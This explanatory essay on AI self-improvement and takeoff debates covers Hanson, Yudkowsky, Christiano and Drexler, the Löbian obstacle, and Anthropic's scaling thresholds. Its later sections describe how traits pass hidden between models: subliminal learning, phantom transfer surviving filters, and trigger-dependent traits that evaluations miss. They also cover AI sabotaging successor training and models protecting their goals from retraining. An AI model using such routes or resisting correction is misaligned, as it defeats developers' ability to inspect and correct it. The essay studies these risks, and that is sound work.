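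Chan and colleagues also define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Such an acceleration can happen without a critical point. In Eth and Davidson's example with r at 0.9, the first year's worth of progress would take about three weeks, even though each doubling would take longer than the last.

In his Hinton Lectures, Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, forecasts much faster gains in AI within a year or two as AI automates AI research (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He could be right about the speed even if this feedback never becomes self-sustaining.

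### How a critical point could pass unnoticed

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, put the threshold in a form that separates it from the speed of progress. Burtsev, who works at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, defined a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

R = χa / σ

Here a is how much a small gain in AI ability could add to research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, review and training and reaches the next system, and σ is how much harder research becomes after the same gain. For illustration, if a gain could make research 12% more productive, half of that benefit was lost before reaching the next system, and the remaining problems were 8% harder, R would be 0.5 × 12 / 8, or 0.75. Improvement sustains itself when R is above 1.

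The formula for R does not include the number of researchers. In Burtsev's basic model, a company that doubles its staff and computing power makes faster progress, but R stays the same, so fast progress doesn't prove that AI has passed the critical point. Slow progress doesn't rule it out, because the effect of passing that point starts at zero and grows smoothly.

The time it takes to build a successor also limits how fast extra progress can grow. If the delay between one system and the next is τ, the growth rate is at most ln(R)/τ, however much research the company does. With R at 1.5 and a delay of four months, extra progress takes at least 6.8 months to double. Halving the delay would halve this minimum.

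Burtsev also showed that a whole industry can pass the critical point before any single company does. For example, if there are two companies, each improvement might lead to 0.6 further improvements at the company that made it and 0.5 at its rival, which reads the first company's papers and hires its staff. Each company alone would then have a reproduction number of 0.6, below the critical value of 1, but together they would have 1.1. An estimate based only on Anthropic's internal data could miss this.

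### What would tell the two cases apart

The curve of AI progress is a poor guide to whether a critical point lies ahead. In the chain model, ten rounds add up to 9.6 if k is 0.99 and 10.5 if k is 1.01. No benchmark is precise enough to reliably measure such a small difference. After a hundred rounds the totals are 63 and 170, but a hundred rounds would take more than thirty years at three models a year.

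Measuring the strength of the feedback for each new model would be more informative. A company could randomly assign research teams to use either the new model or the old one, then compare how much the teams contribute to the next system. If the gain per index point rose from 9% to 11% and then 13%, it would be approaching the 15% threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated. If it stayed at 9% or fell as models improved, there would be no sign of a critical point. Researchers would also have to keep updating the threshold, because it rises if new algorithms become harder to find.

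Tests of AI agents with different budgets could help too. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress more or less stopped once they had spent a few thousand dollars, while human researchers kept finding more. If later agents keep making progress with ten or a hundred times the budget, this would suggest extra AI work can sustain research rather than just find the easy improvements.

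The best experiment to address the dispute over compute would randomly assign research teams different amounts of staff and computing power. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of AI work instead of human work, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Developers could also check how often the method that performs best in small experiments still performs best in the largest ones.

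The most direct evidence would come from a period when a company's staff and chips stopped growing. The rate of improvement should then gradually fall if the company is below the critical point, or keep rising, at least for a while, if it is above it. A chip shortage might create such a period. The period would have to cover several generations of models, because even a company below the critical point could speed up temporarily after switching its whole staff to a much better model.

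Companies already have much of the data needed for these comparisons. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring such reports.

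## Who expected gradual change, and how do those who expect a sudden jump reply?

The best-known forecasts of gradual change come from the economist Robin Hanson, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and the engineer Eric Drexler. All three expected AI to help build better AI, but they doubted that one system would do this suddenly and leave everyone else behind. Yudkowsky has been the main defender of the sudden jump, though his reasons have changed since he debated Hanson in 2008.

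### Hanson's small insights

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary business plan. In the plan, a company called UberTool has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It will keep the improvements to itself and use each one to make the next, until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. In the posts that he and Yudkowsky reprint, Hanson asked what could convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

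The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build tools for building better tools. In 1968 his team gave the public its first look at the mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

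With a premise that Hanson added after the Go program AlphaGo appeared, his argument runs:

- Most of the value of a technology comes from many small innovations, and big ones are rare.
- Many teams produce these innovations and learn from one another.
- Human-level AI would have to be good at almost every kind of mental work in an economy, so it would need far more of them than an ordinary product does.
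- No single team is therefore likely to get far ahead.

The third premise is the added one. Hanson argued that a firm can leap ahead because of one secret innovation, but a nation combines the work of so many firms that a single innovation hardly affects its growth. He expected human-level AI to be more like a nation in this respect.

Hanson didn't rule out a leap. He listed conditions that would help the best competitor pull away from the others, such as large differences in resources, early wins that make later wins easier, and designs that depend on a few crucial choices. Leaks, shared standards and shared suppliers would keep competitors closer together. Yudkowsky agreed with the list but wanted to add "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its own next round of work. He thought this was a large part of why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's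 team had not.

### Has one project raced ahead?

Hanson gave no timetable for the 2020s, but his argument implies that developers would stay close together in capability. Most of the evidence about automated AI research comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, because few other organizations can pay for the computing power. So far none of the three has pulled far ahead of the others, although there are fewer leading developers than Hanson's picture of a broad, sharing economy suggests.

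Hanson's own list explains both facts fairly well. Differences in resources keep most competitors out, while leaks help those at the front keep up with one another. Anthropic seems to take leaks seriously, since it redacted METR's report partly to avoid showing other developers how to go faster. But such secrecy could also help a company get further ahead. METR's estimate of the recent speedup falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, which may be an early sign of a gap.

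Hanson did worse at predicting which kind of AI would come first. He expected computer simulations of human brains to arrive before human-level AI that runs on software not copied from a brain, and this now looks very unlikely. In a 2022 discussion, Christiano defended him against the charge that he had denied recursive self-improvement altogether. Hanson had speculated in his 2016 book *The Age of Em* that within a few years of the first brain simulations, stranger AI systems might double their own productivity in weeks. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mostly about which kind of AI would come first and whether the gains would stay inside one project.

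### What a Go program proved

In 2017, DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, its strongest Go program yet. It used a single neural network to suggest moves and judge positions, while previous AlphaGo programs had used a separate network for each task. It had no hand-designed features and was trained without human games, but it reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself, using four of Google's AI chips.

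Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* ("foom" is slang for a sudden intelligence explosion), counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson. The program improved by discarding all the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries, and DeepMind had not needed a market of specialized components from other companies. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to being so far ahead that nobody bothered to compete.

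None of this involved a program improving itself. Yudkowsky wrote that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM". He admitted that he wouldn't have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress, because reality was more extreme than his own position in the debate.

Yudkowsky also anticipated the objection that Go is a closed system, so a program can learn everything it needs by playing itself, while the real world may contain facts that take much longer to learn. He answered that people had needed centuries to learn Go even though they knew the rules. He added that if Hanson's case now depended on AI being unable to learn facts about the world quickly, that assumption should be written down so that everyone could watch for evidence against it.

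Hanson replied that one capable system built around one simple tool was weak evidence about AI in general. A Go program, like most software products, has a narrow range of abilities, and small teams often make big advances in single products. He thought the best evidence would be the complexity of systems that were both powerful and broad, once people had built some.

Large language models are now broad enough to provide that evidence. They support Yudkowsky's view on design. Karpathy's 8,000 lines of code are enough to build and run a small language model, and a single Claude model can write training data, repair code and run experiments. Hanson had expected a broad system to need many separately developed parts.

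But the models get most of their ability from a huge amount of human-written text, which is the accumulated human knowledge that Hanson thought so important. In 2017 Yudkowsky repeated his old remark that "our accumulated skills are crap". This fairly describes human skill at Go, but it doesn't fit a model that learned to program from programs people wrote.

AlphaGo Zero also created a problem for Yudkowsky's older forecast. If simple systems can make large gains without improving themselves, they might reach human level that way too. By 2021 he could imagine people scaling a system up to human level or somewhat beyond without any recursive self-improvement, and then living with such systems for a while before an intelligence explosion. This was a substantial change, because in 2008 he had ruled out a smooth rise to somewhat superhuman ability without an explosion.

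### Christiano's slow takeoff

Christiano took over as the leading gradualist with his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Its main argument has these steps:

- Before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, because it is easier.
- The slightly worse AI would have almost as large an effect on the economy and on military power.
- People will see this coming and invest heavily, so they won't leave the worse version unbuilt.
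- AI will therefore have transformed the world before the most powerful systems arrive.

He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. The mediocre AI will already have sped up research, so the great one will arrive in a world that is changing fast and will be less of a shock.

To make the disagreement testable, Christiano defined a slow takeoff by world output, the value of everything the world produces in a year. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, quotes his definition: "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" has to come before the first doubling within a single year. An eight-year doubling would likewise come before a two-year one. In yearly growth, these are:

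| Time for world output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 20 years (roughly the recent rate) | 3.5% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

A "slow" takeoff in this sense is faster than any growth the world economy has ever had. Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, so most of what Christiano called slow would be moderate in Bostrom's terms. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of their later debate.

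### Yudkowsky's objections in 2021

Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section, then debated Christiano in an online chat in September 2021. He didn't dispute that a worse AI would come before a better one, but he attacked the next step, that the worse AI would have almost as much effect.

He argued that an AI with 19 of the 20 necessary ideas won't necessarily achieve 95% of the result. A chimpanzee has at least 95% of the machinery of a human brain but can't get 10% of the way to the Moon. An almost critical nuclear pile existed only about an hour before the first critical one. A year before Bitcoin, nobody was running a cryptocurrency with nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

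Christiano had already answered the point about chimpanzees in his essay. He argued that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, so chimpanzees were not selected for being good at science. Engineers, however, will try to make each AI as useful as they can, and if general intelligence is useful, they will build it in as early as possible, while the rest of the system is still weak. Yudkowsky thought this showed only that the two situations were different, not that AI progress would be smooth. In his view, human evolution still proved that a small change in design can bring many new abilities at once.

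Neither side clearly wins this part of the argument, because one example from evolution shows that such jumps are possible but not how common they are when people search for them on purpose.

They also disagreed about investment. Yudkowsky thought investors were bad at recognizing the right path early, so he expected the decisive system to be a strange prototype at the edge of a large field, as the Wright brothers' airplane had been. Christiano thought AlphaGo looked sudden because a large company had entered an area where individual programmers had done much of the work. He expected companies to have spent trillions of dollars on advanced AI by the time it mattered, which would leave few cheap breakthroughs for a newcomer.

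On this point, the record favors Christiano. The systems that now help build their successors come from mainstream AI research and its biggest spenders, and no small project with an unusual design has overtaken them.

Yudkowsky next objected to using world output as a measure. He argued that AI could design a vaccine in a day, but regulators would still take years to approve it. He expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI powerful enough to ignore such obstacles killed everyone. Christiano concluded that their forecasts for the years before then were more similar than he had thought, because Yudkowsky wasn't predicting that someone would suddenly appear with a hugely profitable product.

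World output has not come close to doubling in four years, so events haven't yet tested Christiano's definition. Both of them would have expected slow growth up to now. The definition could also misclassify a slow takeoff in AI research as fast if regulation held back the rest of the economy until very late.

### How long does "mediocre" last?

The most important exchange for seed AI was about self-improvement. Christiano argued that AI would be mediocre at improving itself before it was great at it. Yudkowsky replied that the mediocre AI might come first by only a month, or even an hour. He thought Christiano was making a mistake about feedback, and compared self-improvement to a nuclear pile, which behaves very differently at a multiplication factor of 1.001 than at 0.999.

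He is right about where the two piles end up, but how soon they get there depends on the length of each round. A month is therefore plausible only if the system can improve itself in minutes or if the factor rises far above 1 almost at once.

AI has now been a mediocre AI researcher for much longer than a month. AlphaEvolve was speeding up the training of Gemini in 2025, and by the summer of 2026 Claude was leading a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work, by the company's own count. Yudkowsky could answer that these systems help build their successors but don't improve themselves, so the period he had in mind hasn't started. But he would then be giving up the claim that the first AI able to do useful AI research would soon take over the whole process.

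Christiano predicted that "crappy coding assistants" would gradually become less crappy and speed up programming a great deal before anything more dramatic happened. He was talking with Yudkowsky a few weeks after OpenAI released an early version of Codex, a model that writes programs. Christiano thought it was not yet useful, and guessed that it would earn less than $10 million a year at first and then double its income every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it made a massive leap in two.

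Christiano was right about the direction but probably too cautious about the speed. Five doublings from $10 million a year is $320 million a year, and AI that writes most of the code at a leading AI company is probably worth more than that to that company alone.

In the 2022 discussion, Christiano also predicted that AI would automate AI research in a fairly "dumb" way, by doing the same programming and experiments as people, through many attempts and small steps. This is a good description of the agents that tried 1,601 methods to correct faults in small models. Yudkowsky had expected programmers to give AI a special sense for code, comparable to sight, but Christiano noted that the actual systems were learning to program in much the same style as people and with the same tools.

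He also predicted that by the time AI doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields. His median guess was about a trillion. METR's estimate suggests that AI had roughly doubled the pace of research at Anthropic by October 2026, though perhaps not across the whole field. The prediction is hard to check using company accounts, because customers can gain much more from a product than they pay for it.

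Gradual progress of this kind needn't stay slow. In 2021 Christiano suggested that once AI had made all of AI research twice as fast, the next doubling might take six months, the one after that three, and so on. If the whole field had reached the first doubling in October 2026, the second would come in April 2027 and the third in July. He meant this as an illustration and didn't forecast dates. But in his 2026 lectures he expects much faster gains within a year or two, and that looks less like a change of mind in light of the earlier sketch.

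### Drexler's services

Hanson and Christiano mostly argued about how fast AI would improve. Drexler, who was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued about what would be doing the improving. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, started from the way people actually make AI systems:

- AI systems come out of research and development, which consists of many separate tasks.
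- AI can automate these tasks one after another, including the tasks of AI research.
- As it takes over more of them, AI technology comes closer and closer to improving itself, without any system having to modify itself.
- An agent that rewrites itself is therefore unnecessary, and by the time one is easy to build, the world will already have other AI at a superintelligent level.

In this account, agents are one product of AI development, and progress doesn't depend on them. Drexler called the result "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a job for people, such as translating a text or developing a new service. He still thought this could lead to an intelligence explosion, and considered automated research the most direct path to one. People could guide the research without necessarily slowing it down, by setting goals and monitoring results from outside its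 main loop.

This forecast comes closest of the three to how companies now use AI to build AI. The improvement happens in a development pipeline, one model helps make another, and people set the goals. Experiments with self-rewriting scaffolds have produced useful tools, but they don't drive progress at the big companies.

Drexler was less accurate about how developers would build broad abilities. He thought combining specialized systems would work best, but companies have found it more useful to train one general model and give it many jobs. Agents also do more of the work than his account suggests, but they still work on tasks that people give them, so they are closer to his services than to the independent agent he was arguing against. Human oversight also does slow work down in at least one place, Anthropic's code review.

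A defender of sudden jumps in the 2022 discussion argued that services might not stay separate, because people didn't evolve one ability for astrophysics and another for biochemistry. The same general intelligence was enough for all the sciences, which developed within a few centuries of one another. An AI that could really do one science might therefore soon be able to do the rest, crossing many thresholds at about the same time. General models make this more plausible than it was in 2019, though so far their abilities have been very uneven.

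### A jump that needs no self-improvement

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went further than Yudkowsky in separating the jump from self-improvement. He wrote in 2022 that his expectation of a jump did not depend on self-improvement. Human ancestors had crossed a threshold without redesigning their own brains, he argued, and he expected similar shocks in AI. He guessed that he, Yudkowsky, or both had earlier confused the threshold for self-improvement with other thresholds, and he apologized.

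Soares also thought self-improvement would be easier to start in a cleanly designed mind than in a "huge opaque model". Since companies are building huge opaque models, self-improvement might not matter until after the most dangerous period. This is close to what luzr said in 2008, and accepting it means giving up much of the original case for seed AI.

Christiano asked why AI should be so much better at AI research than at everything else. If it reached human level in research at about the same time as in other work, research would speed up over years, alongside the rest of the economy. He thought each new coding model made this picture more likely. He also denied that the point at which improvements begin to sustain themselves is special. He thought it comes well before takeoff, and that progress beyond it is slow at first but keeps accelerating.

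The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, answers the question "Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?" with "Probably." They accept that some measures, such as the length of the tasks AI can complete, have risen fairly smoothly, but argue that a smooth rise in one quantity can lead to an abrupt change in another. For example, our ancestors' brains grew gradually to three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the difference between what humans and chimpanzees can do is enormous.

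They argue that nobody knows which change made the difference in humans, so nobody can tell how far AI is from a similar threshold. The missing piece might be better long-term memory or the ability to build smarter AI. *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?* gives a "decent chance" that people will lose control once AI can automate all of AI research, perhaps inside a company and without warning to the outside world.

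The comparison with brains is weaker than it looks. By the supplement's own figures, one of them unofficial, models grew about a thousandfold in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, or more than six triplings. The models became far more capable, but researchers could track the improvement on a curve, and no single tripling produced a gap like the one between chimpanzees and people.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main conclusion, that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, no longer depends on a fast takeoff. They think it follows if AI keeps getting better until it surpasses people, whether that takes weeks or decades. In their view, the possibility of a threshold only makes it more urgent to act.

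### Is a smooth approach evidence against a jump?

If a jump can happen only after a critical point, then smooth progress before that point is not evidence for or against a later jump, because both sides would have predicted it. A nuclear pile just below the critical level is quiet, and taking that as a sign of safety would be a serious mistake.

This argument works only while we are clearly below the critical point, and those who expect a jump don't know where that point is. If they thought the jump might come early, when AI had automated only a small part of research, then each further step without one is slight evidence against their view. Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks the two views equally likely, and that the sudden view implied a 30% chance of a jump by now. Seeing no jump should lower the probability of the sudden view from 50% to 41%.

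Yudkowsky said in 2008 that if AI rose fairly smoothly to average human ability, that would count somewhat against him. AI has so far followed that course more closely than the course of self-improvement he thought more likely.

### What each side would count against itself

Hanson asked for a formal collection of data on software projects. He never put the chance of a sudden local takeoff at zero, and he would have to raise his estimate if some group of AI programs turned out to have much broader uses and much larger single advances than other software.

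Christiano named several developments that would count against his view. If human gatekeepers became such a bottleneck that AI could never double the pace of research, he said, "I will have been wrong". He would also be wrong if the world were transformed within a few years of 2021, before AI had time to become a huge industry. He would move toward Yudkowsky's view if total world spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year, since a rush of money could produce the sudden gains that steady investment prevents.

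When Christiano asked for a prediction that could be proved wrong before the end of the world, Yudkowsky had much less to offer. He agreed that 10% growth in the world economy, clearly due to AI, would look like the start of Christiano's scenario, but said it was also consistent with his own view. Christiano objected that someone who makes so few predictions shouldn't claim that events keep proving him right. The objection is fair for AlphaGo and GPT-3, which Yudkowsky often cited as evidence for his view over Hanson's, although he had not predicted either.

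Other defenders of the sudden jump now expect it to come from a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet. *Foom & Doom 1* defends the old scenario in which a small team with little computing power builds a system that becomes superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. Its author doesn't expect language models to become superintelligent, so their steady progress doesn't count against the scenario. The essay answers the objection that someone would already have found a much better kind of AI by noting that people sometimes overlook simple and profitable ideas for decades, such as putting wheels on suitcases. The view could still be proved wrong if companies reached superintelligence by gradually improving the language models they already have.

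## How did the idea of a self-rewriting AI shape safety research?

If a single program is going to rewrite itself repeatedly, people have to give it the right goals before the first rewrite, and those goals have to survive every later one. Safety researchers who expected a seed AI worked on this problem for more than a decade. The problem is different when companies build a series of models with AI's help, because each new model gets its goals from its own training. People then have a chance to inspect and correct every generation, but faults can pass from one model to the next through the work AI does to help build it.

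### Goals that survive a rewrite

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, asked how to build a "Friendly" AI, one that helps people and doesn't harm them, if that AI could change anything about itself. He planned for an AI that would become superintelligent within weeks or hours without people's help, partly because he thought this was the most likely course and partly as an engineering precaution. The builders of a toll bridge should likewise assume light traffic when they estimate revenue and heavy trucks when they design the bridge. A method that keeps a very powerful AI safe should also work for a weaker one, but the reverse may not be true. Under his assumptions, the first version had to be free of any mistake that people couldn't undo.

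He warned that "You cannot coerce a self-modifying AI." Programmers could add code that makes a young AI believe the sky is green, whatever its cameras show, but a more capable AI would eventually notice the anomaly and correct it. A hard-coded rule against harming people would fail in the same way if the AI had no reason of its own to keep it. Adding more rules to protect it wouldn't help, because the AI could edit those too.

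Yudkowsky thought goals would last if the AI had reasons to keep them. It would judge a change to its own code like any other action, by whether the results would serve its current goals. For example, an AI that runs a city's traffic with the goal of preventing accidents might consider a rewrite that would make speed its only goal. It would reject the rewrite because it would predict more accidents.

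The same reasoning would lead an AI to keep bad goals. An AI that cared only about speed would refuse a rewrite that made it care about accidents. Yudkowsky therefore wanted an AI to treat its current goals as the programmers' possibly mistaken attempt to describe what is good, and to want to correct the mistakes, rather than preserve those goals unconditionally. He thought that getting an AI to want this was the problem unique to the field.

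Even an AI that acts to preserve its goals could damage them by accident when it rewrites itself, and the total risk grows with each rewrite. If each rewrite has a chance p of damaging the goals, they survive n rewrites with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. At a risk of one in a thousand per rewrite, the chance that they survive a thousand rewrites is 37%. Raising that chance to 99% requires a risk of about one in a hundred thousand per rewrite. Ordinary testing can't easily show that a change is that safe, so some researchers turned to mathematical proof.

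### The Löbian obstacle

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals. Such agents "tile", like a repeating pattern on a floor. The results apply to self-modification as well as to building successors, because a program that rewrites itself is in effect choosing its successor. Christiano helped refine the work at a workshop in 2012.

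Like Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, the simplest agent of this kind acts only on proof. Call its axioms and rules of reasoning T. It takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action is safe. It runs into trouble when it considers building a more capable successor that follows the same rule:

1. The agent can't check all the successor's future actions in advance. If it could work them all out, it would hardly need the successor.
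2. It does know that the successor will act only when it has proved in T that the action is safe.
3. To conclude that the successor will be safe, the agent therefore has to prove that whatever T proves safe really is safe.
4. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, rules this out for any sound system of the relevant kind. If T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true", then T can already prove S itself.
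5. If the agent could prove the statement in step 3 for every possible action, T would therefore prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones. Its proofs of safety would be worthless.

In symbols, where □S means "T proves S", the theorem is that if T ⊢ □S → S, then T ⊢ S. When S is a contradiction, this implies Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

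The agent must therefore reject a successor that reasons exactly as reliably as it does. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this inability to establish trust through proof the Löbian obstacle. "Trust" here means only that the agent can prove the successor's conclusions will be true. The agent may lack that proof even if the successor would do nothing wrong.

One way around this obstacle is to build a successor with weaker axioms. An agent whose axioms include the statement "T is reliable", where T is a weaker set of axioms, can approve a successor that uses only T. But that successor then needs still weaker axioms for its own successor. An agent that started with ten such statements among its axioms could approve ten generations before using them up. This is a poor basis for an AI that is supposed to become more capable with every generation. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to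 avoid the obstacle, but these only partly solved the underlying problem.

The obstacle also depends on the demand for proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing out that it doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would preserve their properties, but the paper sketches the first basic results showing that they would, for agents that choose the action with the best expected outcome. This is closer to how a real system would have to reason, though the agents are still idealized, with goals written down in mathematical form.

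### Faults that pass between models

Nobody writes down a language model's goals in that form. Developers train each model on examples and rewards that they hope will produce good behavior. The previous model's good behavior is some evidence, but no guarantee, that a similar procedure will work again.

People can test each model before using it, and can retrain or abandon it, which Yudkowsky's plan could not assume. Eadicicco (2026) reported on November 30, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Such a pause doesn't by itself stop a company from using a model internally to build the next one.

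When AI works throughout the development pipeline, a fault in one model can reach its successor in several ways:

- Data: a model writes training examples that carry one of its own traits.
- Feedback: a model that judges answers prefers flattering ones, so the successor learns to flatter.
- Code: an agent makes an error in the training program, and the successor never sees some of its safety examples.
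- Evaluation: a model tests the successor and overlooks a fault that both of them have.

None of these routes requires a model to have a plan. A model could also use them for deliberate sabotage, which would be harder to find because the model would try to hide it.

### Subliminal learning

Filtering the data seems an obvious defense against the first of these. If people remove every example that expresses a bad trait, the successor should have nothing to learn it from. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect that undermines this defense, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the basic experiment, which works as follows:

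1. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. They give it sequences of three-digit numbers and ask it to continue them.
3. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. They train a second model, the student, on the remaining sequences. The student starts as a copy of the same base model and never sees the instruction about cats.
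5. They ask the student many times, in different words, what its favorite animal is.

The student often answers "cat", although it has seen only numbers. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in several of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In the open model Qwen2.5-7B, they found it only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds that computer code and written-out reasoning can carry a teacher's traits, and that misaligned behavior can spread this way too.

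Cloud and colleagues concluded that the effect in numbers occurs only if the teacher and student share a base model. One proposed explanation is that a model's tokens, the pieces of text it works with, are entangled, so making "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers slightly more likely. The teacher would then write those numbers more often, and learning to write them would make the student more likely to write "owl". Two models trained separately would probably link words and numbers differently, so the signal would mostly be lost.

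This condition would protect a company if each new model started from scratch, but not if a model writes data for a later version built on the same base. The condition also may not be strict, since *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found weak transfer between different base models.

Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes less computing power than full training because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, full training can adjust all 16 million numbers, while the smallest LoRA addition (rank 1) has 8,000. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared with full training, and they called it a fragile artifact of the method.

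Feng and colleagues disputed this after choosing the best learning rate, the size of each training step, for each rank. They trained students on about 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that favored cats. A fully trained student named the cat as its favorite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with a rank-1 addition. The effect weakened steadily as the rank rose and the students had more room to change. Feng and colleagues suspect that a student with little room to change can imitate the numbers only in a simple way, and that sharing the teacher's preference is one such way.

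More data also strengthened the effect, as long as the examples weren't repeats. Learning the preference took orders of magnitude more data with full training than with a rank-2 addition. This is not very reassuring, because AI companies can generate enormous amounts of training data.

More worrying for safety testing, the trait can easily stay hidden. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, the student's training examples began with an instruction that identified it as ChatGPT. When the test questions began with the same instruction, the student's answers mentioned wolves, the teacher's favorite, 97.9% of the time. Without it, they mentioned wolves 13.0% of the time, not much more than the 8.9% before training. An evaluator who left out the instruction could easily have missed the problem. Feng and colleagues saw something similar when students gave their own name, "Qwen", as their favorite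 animal but kept mentioning the teacher's animal in ordinary answers.

Better filters may help with text that people can read. In a related effect called phantom transfer, a teacher with a preference for, say, the United Kingdom answers ordinary requests. An AI judge that knows about the preference removes every answer that hints at it, but students trained on the remaining answers still acquire it. Jürß and Liò (2026) report in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* that none of the defenses researchers had tested on the data reliably detected or removed such a bias. Their own method compares the answers with clean ones and looks for topics that the difference resembles. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, it scored 0.83 at identifying the topic when they knew which teacher model had written the data, and 0.46 when they did not.

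These experiments show that a trait can outlast an attempt to remove it. Yudkowsky worried that good goals would get lost from one version to the next, but unwanted goals can also persist without any system trying to preserve them. The experiments mostly transmit harmless preferences that researchers introduced on purpose, so they don't show that dangerous goals are spreading through real training data.

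### What Anthropic's thresholds measure

Companies now have written rules for deciding when AI's part in AI research has become dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, has a threshold for automated research that the company can reach in either of two ways:

- Automation: its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
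- Acceleration: AI plausibly doubles the pace of progress. The company may observe the doubling or only expect it, and continuing the trend must seem likely to speed progress up further.

Doubling is a demanding standard because it requires the company to make two years' worth of progress in one. If better methods and more computing power together used to give a ninefold gain each year, the company would now need an 81-fold gain. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that the test concerns progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. The difference is important because its staff already reported producing about four times as much with AI.

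Neither route mentions self-modification. An agent that rewrote its scaffold every hour would reach the threshold only if it sped up progress enormously or could replace the staff, while a company could reach it by building successors quickly, even if its models never touched their own code or weights. The policy addresses the older worry about goals in a separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, which covers systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with lasting consequences. Its main example is AI systems inside an AI company that could "manipulate how their successor systems are trained" or tamper with evidence about their safety.

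Anthropic can meet the acceleration threshold before any single model does, because the test covers expected progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company announced on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In September, it had reported a smaller speedup with Claude Opus 5.5.

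Crossing the threshold doesn't automatically stop development. Anthropic's plan for this level includes stronger security, logs of all critical AI development and systematic tests of Claude's behavior. The company also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but won't commit to following them alone. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called an earlier version of the policy a plan of action and not a set of commitments, because the company can change it at any time. That criticism still applies, although a public threshold gives outsiders something specific to hold the company to.

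### Did the older work address the wrong system?

The self-rewriting agents that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied have explicit goals and act on proofs. Today's models have neither explicit goals nor axioms from which anyone could prove that they are safe. The older work also concentrated on how an agent could pass its goals on intact to its successors. When people develop successive generations of a model, they want to be able to change its goals between generations, so a model that protected its goals from further training would be a serious problem.

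In 2001, Yudkowsky did consider a system more like today's. In a table of assumptions, he listed neural networks that cannot inspect themselves among the easier cases, because such an AI would lack the skill to rewrite its goals or resist changes to them. But he listed an AI whose thinking people can't observe among the harder cases. Today's models have both properties, since they can't edit their goals directly and their developers can't fully read those goals.

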